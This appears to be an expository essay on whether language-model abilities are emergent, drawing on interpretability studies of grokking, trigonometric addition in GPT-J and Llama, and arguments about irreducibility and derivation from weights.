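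Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, though they doubted that this fully explained the sudden improvements. Exact matching can also be a fair measure. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model that goes from nine correct digits to all ten becomes much more useful.

### Later evidence about the jumps

Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predicted their training text instead of by size. On two large collections of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the prediction error fell below a certain level, even when models were scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt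 changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

Chance explains part of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines, for example, the starting weights. At many sizes, some models generalised well and others badly, with few in between. This split remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error.

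To see how this produces a jump, suppose that successful models score 90%, failed ones score 0%, and 30%, 45% and 60% of models succeed at three increasing sizes. The average score rises from 27% to 41% to 54%, but the most common score is 0% at the first two sizes and 90% at the third. Researchers who can afford to train only one large model of each size will probably see a sudden jump in score. In this example, they could predict the probability of success but not the result of a single run.

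Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models at the moment of a jump in ability in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied models with up to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. This ability appeared at different times in models with different random seeds, and usually earlier in larger models.

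The jump coincided with changes in the *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses at each point. One head had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The task needs both, which helps explain why the ability appeared suddenly. The researchers then put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before it. This change alone gave the earlier copy most of the ability.

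The models and tasks were simple, so larger models may acquire other abilities differently. But in these models, researchers explained an ability that appeared abruptly and unpredictably by changes in identifiable parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking for such changes whenever a jump in ability is claimed, and also trying other scores, prompts and subsets of the test.

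### Deriving behaviour by running the model

The general argument that running a program derives its behaviour also applies to language models. When a model answers a question, the program turns each token into a list of numbers. It puts these through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. A random number usually decides between the likely ones. The program adds the chosen token to the text and starts again. The argument runs as follows:

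1. The weights, the input, the random numbers and the program's rules together determine every output.
2. The rules are ordinary arithmetic, which anyone with enough time could carry out.
3. An ability is a pattern in the outputs, such as giving the right answer to most addition problems.
4. Therefore, anyone with enough time could derive the ability from the weights and the rules.

Someone could run a large language model on all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and count how many it adds correctly. Its ability to add them is therefore at most weakly emergent, meaning that the ability can be derived from the model's parts, though perhaps only by simulation.

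Broad's test leads to the same conclusion, because neurons combine by the same rules in a small network as in a large one. Someone who had studied only small networks could apply those rules to the largest model.

The micro-state has to include details such as the order in which the processors add numbers. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on that order. Havlík lists this among the reasons that models seem unpredictable, but agrees that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. A micro-state that includes the order of operations fully determines the output.

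The case for causal closure is also easier to make for language models than for brains. Engineers design computer chips to carry out arithmetic correctly and can test whether they do. If an ability independently influenced the output, the computer would produce tokens that the arithmetic did not imply. Performing the same operations in the same order on a second computer would reveal the difference.

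As with any simulation, running the model would not reveal whether it had experiences, so the argument leaves that possibility open.

### What the derivation leaves out

A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one every second would take about 500 years. They would then know the model's next token was "7", but they might still not know why the model was good at arithmetic.

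Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of a puzzling case. She wants to know whether the model tracks how the disease's causes and symptoms are connected or only matches familiar phrases. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the calculation would not by itself answer this, because the same kind of description applies to good and bad diagnoses alike.

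The doctor does need a different description. But whether the model tracks the causes of the disease depends on what its weights do, so two models with identical weights and programs could not differ on this. To find out whether a model tracks those causes, someone has to work out which patterns in its arithmetic matter.

The weights explain why the model gives a certain answer, but not why it has those weights rather than others. To explain that, we need the starting weights, the training text and the rule for adjusting the weights. Training is a computation, so in principle someone could derive the final weights from these. The derivation would have to be extremely precise. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ altered the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. As with chaotic weather, the outcome still follows from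 the starting conditions, even though tiny differences in them matter.

Much of the explanation lies outside the model, in training text that contains correct sums because people worked them out. Krakauer and colleagues call systems such as language models "knowledge-in", because they absorb structure from a complicated environment, and contrast them with "knowledge-out" systems such as gases, in which many simple, similar parts produce complicated behaviour. Training adjusts every weight individually, so the values of the weights explain far more than the general rules for neurons do. The environment's role does not reduce what the parts explain, since whatever it contributed to the finished model is now in the weights.

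### A small network that learned to add

Researchers have sometimes found an explanation much shorter than the full calculation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer *transformer*, a tiny version of the design behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

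The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed success *grokking*.

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. If a clock hand turns through an angle proportional to a and then through one proportional to b, its final position represents a + b, and passing 113 brings it back round to the start. For numbers a and b, the network does the following:

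1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that determines how far the hand turns for each step.

2. It combines these according to two standard identities:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, it calculates

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

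4. It does this for several values of k and adds the results to get a score for each c. The answer with the highest score wins.

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only when c is the right answer. But with a single value of k, some wrong answers would score about 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

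The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies, one for each value of k, reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. A formula with only five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values slightly improved the predictions.

Their account also explains the sudden success. The rotation method grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The jump came later, as the part of training that penalises large weights removed those answers.

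A person can follow this explanation from the weights to the answer, and it shows why the method works for pairs of numbers the network has never seen. For most purposes, we can predict the network's answer without simulating it. Its ability to add is therefore probably not even weakly emergent under Bedau's definition.

Multiplication modulo a prime number took longer to explain. Networks learned it just as well, but their weights seemed to involve every frequency, and some researchers concluded that the networks' method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication reveals a simple pattern in which the network converts multiplication into addition.

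One can do the same by hand with the remainders after division by 7. The powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, in that order. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their positions in the list, second and third, to get five. The fifth remainder is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

### Addition in larger models

A language model trained on general text is much harder to explain from its parts. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with between 6 and 8 billion weights as they added numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the models represent each number by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10, for example, corresponds to its last digit.

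In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, attention heads bring the two numbers together. Some middle layers of neurons then form a representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Unmodified, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. When the researchers kept only 1% of its neurons active and fixed the rest at their average values, it could still complete 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the active neurons with values from formulas based on the circles, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

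Their explanation is incomplete because they could not isolate the middle step, in which the model combines the two numbers. They suspect that the model does this with trigonometric identities, as the small network does. They also warn that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. These are 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. On questions such as what time it will be in a certain number of hours, the researchers measured the effect of changing them:

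| Change to the layer | Accuracy on hours |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Only the 28 neurons active | 79% |
| The 28 neurons switched off | 48% |
| The signs of the 28 neurons' outputs reversed | 17% |

The 28 neurons clearly matter, but the model still gets almost half the questions right without them, so other parts must be able to produce some of the correct answers. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is typical. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and several combinations might be enough to produce it.

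This makes it hard to say how much of an ability an explanation covers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes Llama 3 8B as adding digit by digit, with about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers belonging to groups that handle particular digits. This does not contradict the figure of 28 neurons, because 60% is the share of neurons that respond to individual digits, while 28 is the number in a single layer that are nearly enough for the task.

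A common measure, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses, is *faithfulness*:

Faithfulness = (score with only the chosen parts − score with no working parts) / (score of the full model − score with no working parts)

If the full model scores 0.9, a model with every part fixed at its average scores 0.1, and the chosen parts alone score 0.7, the faithfulness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 75%. But in that experiment the researchers left the attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched, so high faithfulness would show that the chosen neurons provide most of the later neurons' contribution, but not that they perform the whole task.

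These explanations are incomplete, but the missing part does not depend on an unknown law. Researchers can change any weight, run the model again and see exactly what happens, which chemists in 1925 could not do with the electrons in silver chloride.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues think most talk of emergence in language models misuses the word. They note that most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with a sudden gain in ability, which they consider insufficient. A program may start working only when its last line is added, for example, but nobody would call it emergent for that reason.

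They ask for a simpler description of what happens inside the network that predicts its behaviour while ignoring individual weights. Researchers would have to identify a few internal quantities that account for a model's ability. This is close to Carroll and Parola's condition for useful coarse-graining.

One candidate Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It seems to have formed an internal record of the board. They consider the evidence incomplete, partly because another study described the same record as a large collection of separate rules of thumb (a "bag of heuristics"), which would be less of a simplification. The modular addition network looks like a better candidate, because positions on five circles predict its answers almost perfectly.

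On this definition, explaining an ability can show that it is emergent, whereas someone who means strong emergence would conclude from the same explanation that it is not.

Krakauer and colleagues add that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This criterion is harder to apply than it sounds, because training can determine what a network does without determining how. Nanda and colleagues trained their network to give the right sums, but the training did not specify that it use circles to compute them. The simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for concerns how a network produces its results.

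### Whether irreducibility limits interpretability

Havlík argues that these abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them analytically. In his view, we cannot infer what a network can do from what each neuron does, or what the neurons do from the network's abilities. He compares this with Bedau's cellular automata, whose later states we can find only by simulation, though he prefers to say that an ability has to be "realised". He concludes that a detailed account of the neurons will not explain how a network generalises.

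If this means that there is usually no short formula for a network's behaviour, it may well be true, and the behaviour is then weakly emergent. But Havlík also says that deducing the behaviour from the neurons is impossible in principle, which conflicts with his view that a network with fixed weights is deterministic. A complete description of every neuron's activity includes the output neurons, so anyone who had that description for every relevant input would already know whether the network could add.

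The small network is also a counterexample to the claim that no one can derive a network's abilities from its neurons without simulating it. A defender of this claim could reply that Nanda and colleagues knew the network could add before they studied its weights, and that finding an unknown ability would be much harder. That is a fair point about the difficulty of research, but, like Leggett's point about Ohm's law, it does not make the derivation invalid.

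Havlík's position suggests a more practical worry about *interpretability* research, which tries to describe what happens inside a network in terms people can understand. If a model's calculation is irreducible, meaning that nothing reaches the same outputs in fewer steps, every shorter description must be wrong somewhere. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who found that describing even simple answers faithfully seemed to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

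Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible in this sense, and for some tasks they are not. GPT-J could still add with 99% of its neurons fixed at constant values, so much of its usual calculation is unnecessary for addition. Irreducibility would rule out only exact shortcuts, and people can learn a lot from an approximate account, as they do from the gas law.

Some knowledge may have no short description simply because it consists of many unrelated facts. If a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people, no formula will replace the list. Each answer could still have a simple explanation, such as that certain weights connect a name with a date, but a complete account of the ability would be as long as the list.

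Approximate explanations are least useful to someone who needs a guarantee. Suppose a company wants to be certain that its model will never give instructions for making a weapon. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody can try them all, and an explanation that accounts for 95% of the model's behaviour might leave out the rare prompts that matter. Broad's archangel could run the model on every prompt, but the company would need an explanation that is short enough to use and still accurate for those rare prompts.
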